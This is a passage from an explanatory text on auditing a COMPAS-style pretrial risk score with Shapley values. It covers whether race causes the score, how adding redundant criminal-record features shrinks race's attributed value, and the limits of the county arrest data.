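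The cohort values don't show that race causes the score either. Part of the association between race and the score comes from the age difference, and changing someone's race wouldn't change their age. But if discrimination by police led to more arrests of Black people, race would affect the score through prior arrests. The records don't show how much of the association arises this way. Researchers also disagree about whether it makes sense to ask if race causes the score. The statistician Paul Holland held that only something we could in principle manipulate can have a causal effect, and Judea Pearl replied that by that rule the moon doesn't cause the tides.

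### How the other features change the credit for race

Like any Shapley value, the value of race depends on which other features the auditor includes. Suppose that a detailed criminal record contains everything that race tells us about the prediction. Race then contributes 0.098 for an average Black defendant if it becomes known before the record, and nothing if it becomes known afterwards. Adding further columns that carry the same information as the record reduces its value:

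| Features besides race | Average value of race for Black defendants |
|---|---|
| None | 0.098 |
| The criminal record | 0.049 |
| Two versions of the record | 0.033 |
| Ten versions of the record | 0.009 |

Leaving out prior arrests could increase race's value, because race would then stand in for some of the missing information. The residual's value of $-0.036$ also depends on using these five features with these levels.

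The auditor should therefore also report the first and last contributions. In this audit, the first contribution shows that, among these defendants, high-risk predictions were about 25 percentage points more common for Black people than for White people. The work of Rudin and colleagues suggests that race adds little information beyond age and criminal history.

Extending either statement beyond these records would need more evidence. The data cover pretrial defendants in one county, and researchers have questioned whether they are suitable for evaluating COMPAS, which courts also use for probation and parole. The outcome is a new arrest within two years, so it misses crimes that didn't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Mase and colleagues think the data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS, and they had no data for comparing its fairness with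 that of human judges.
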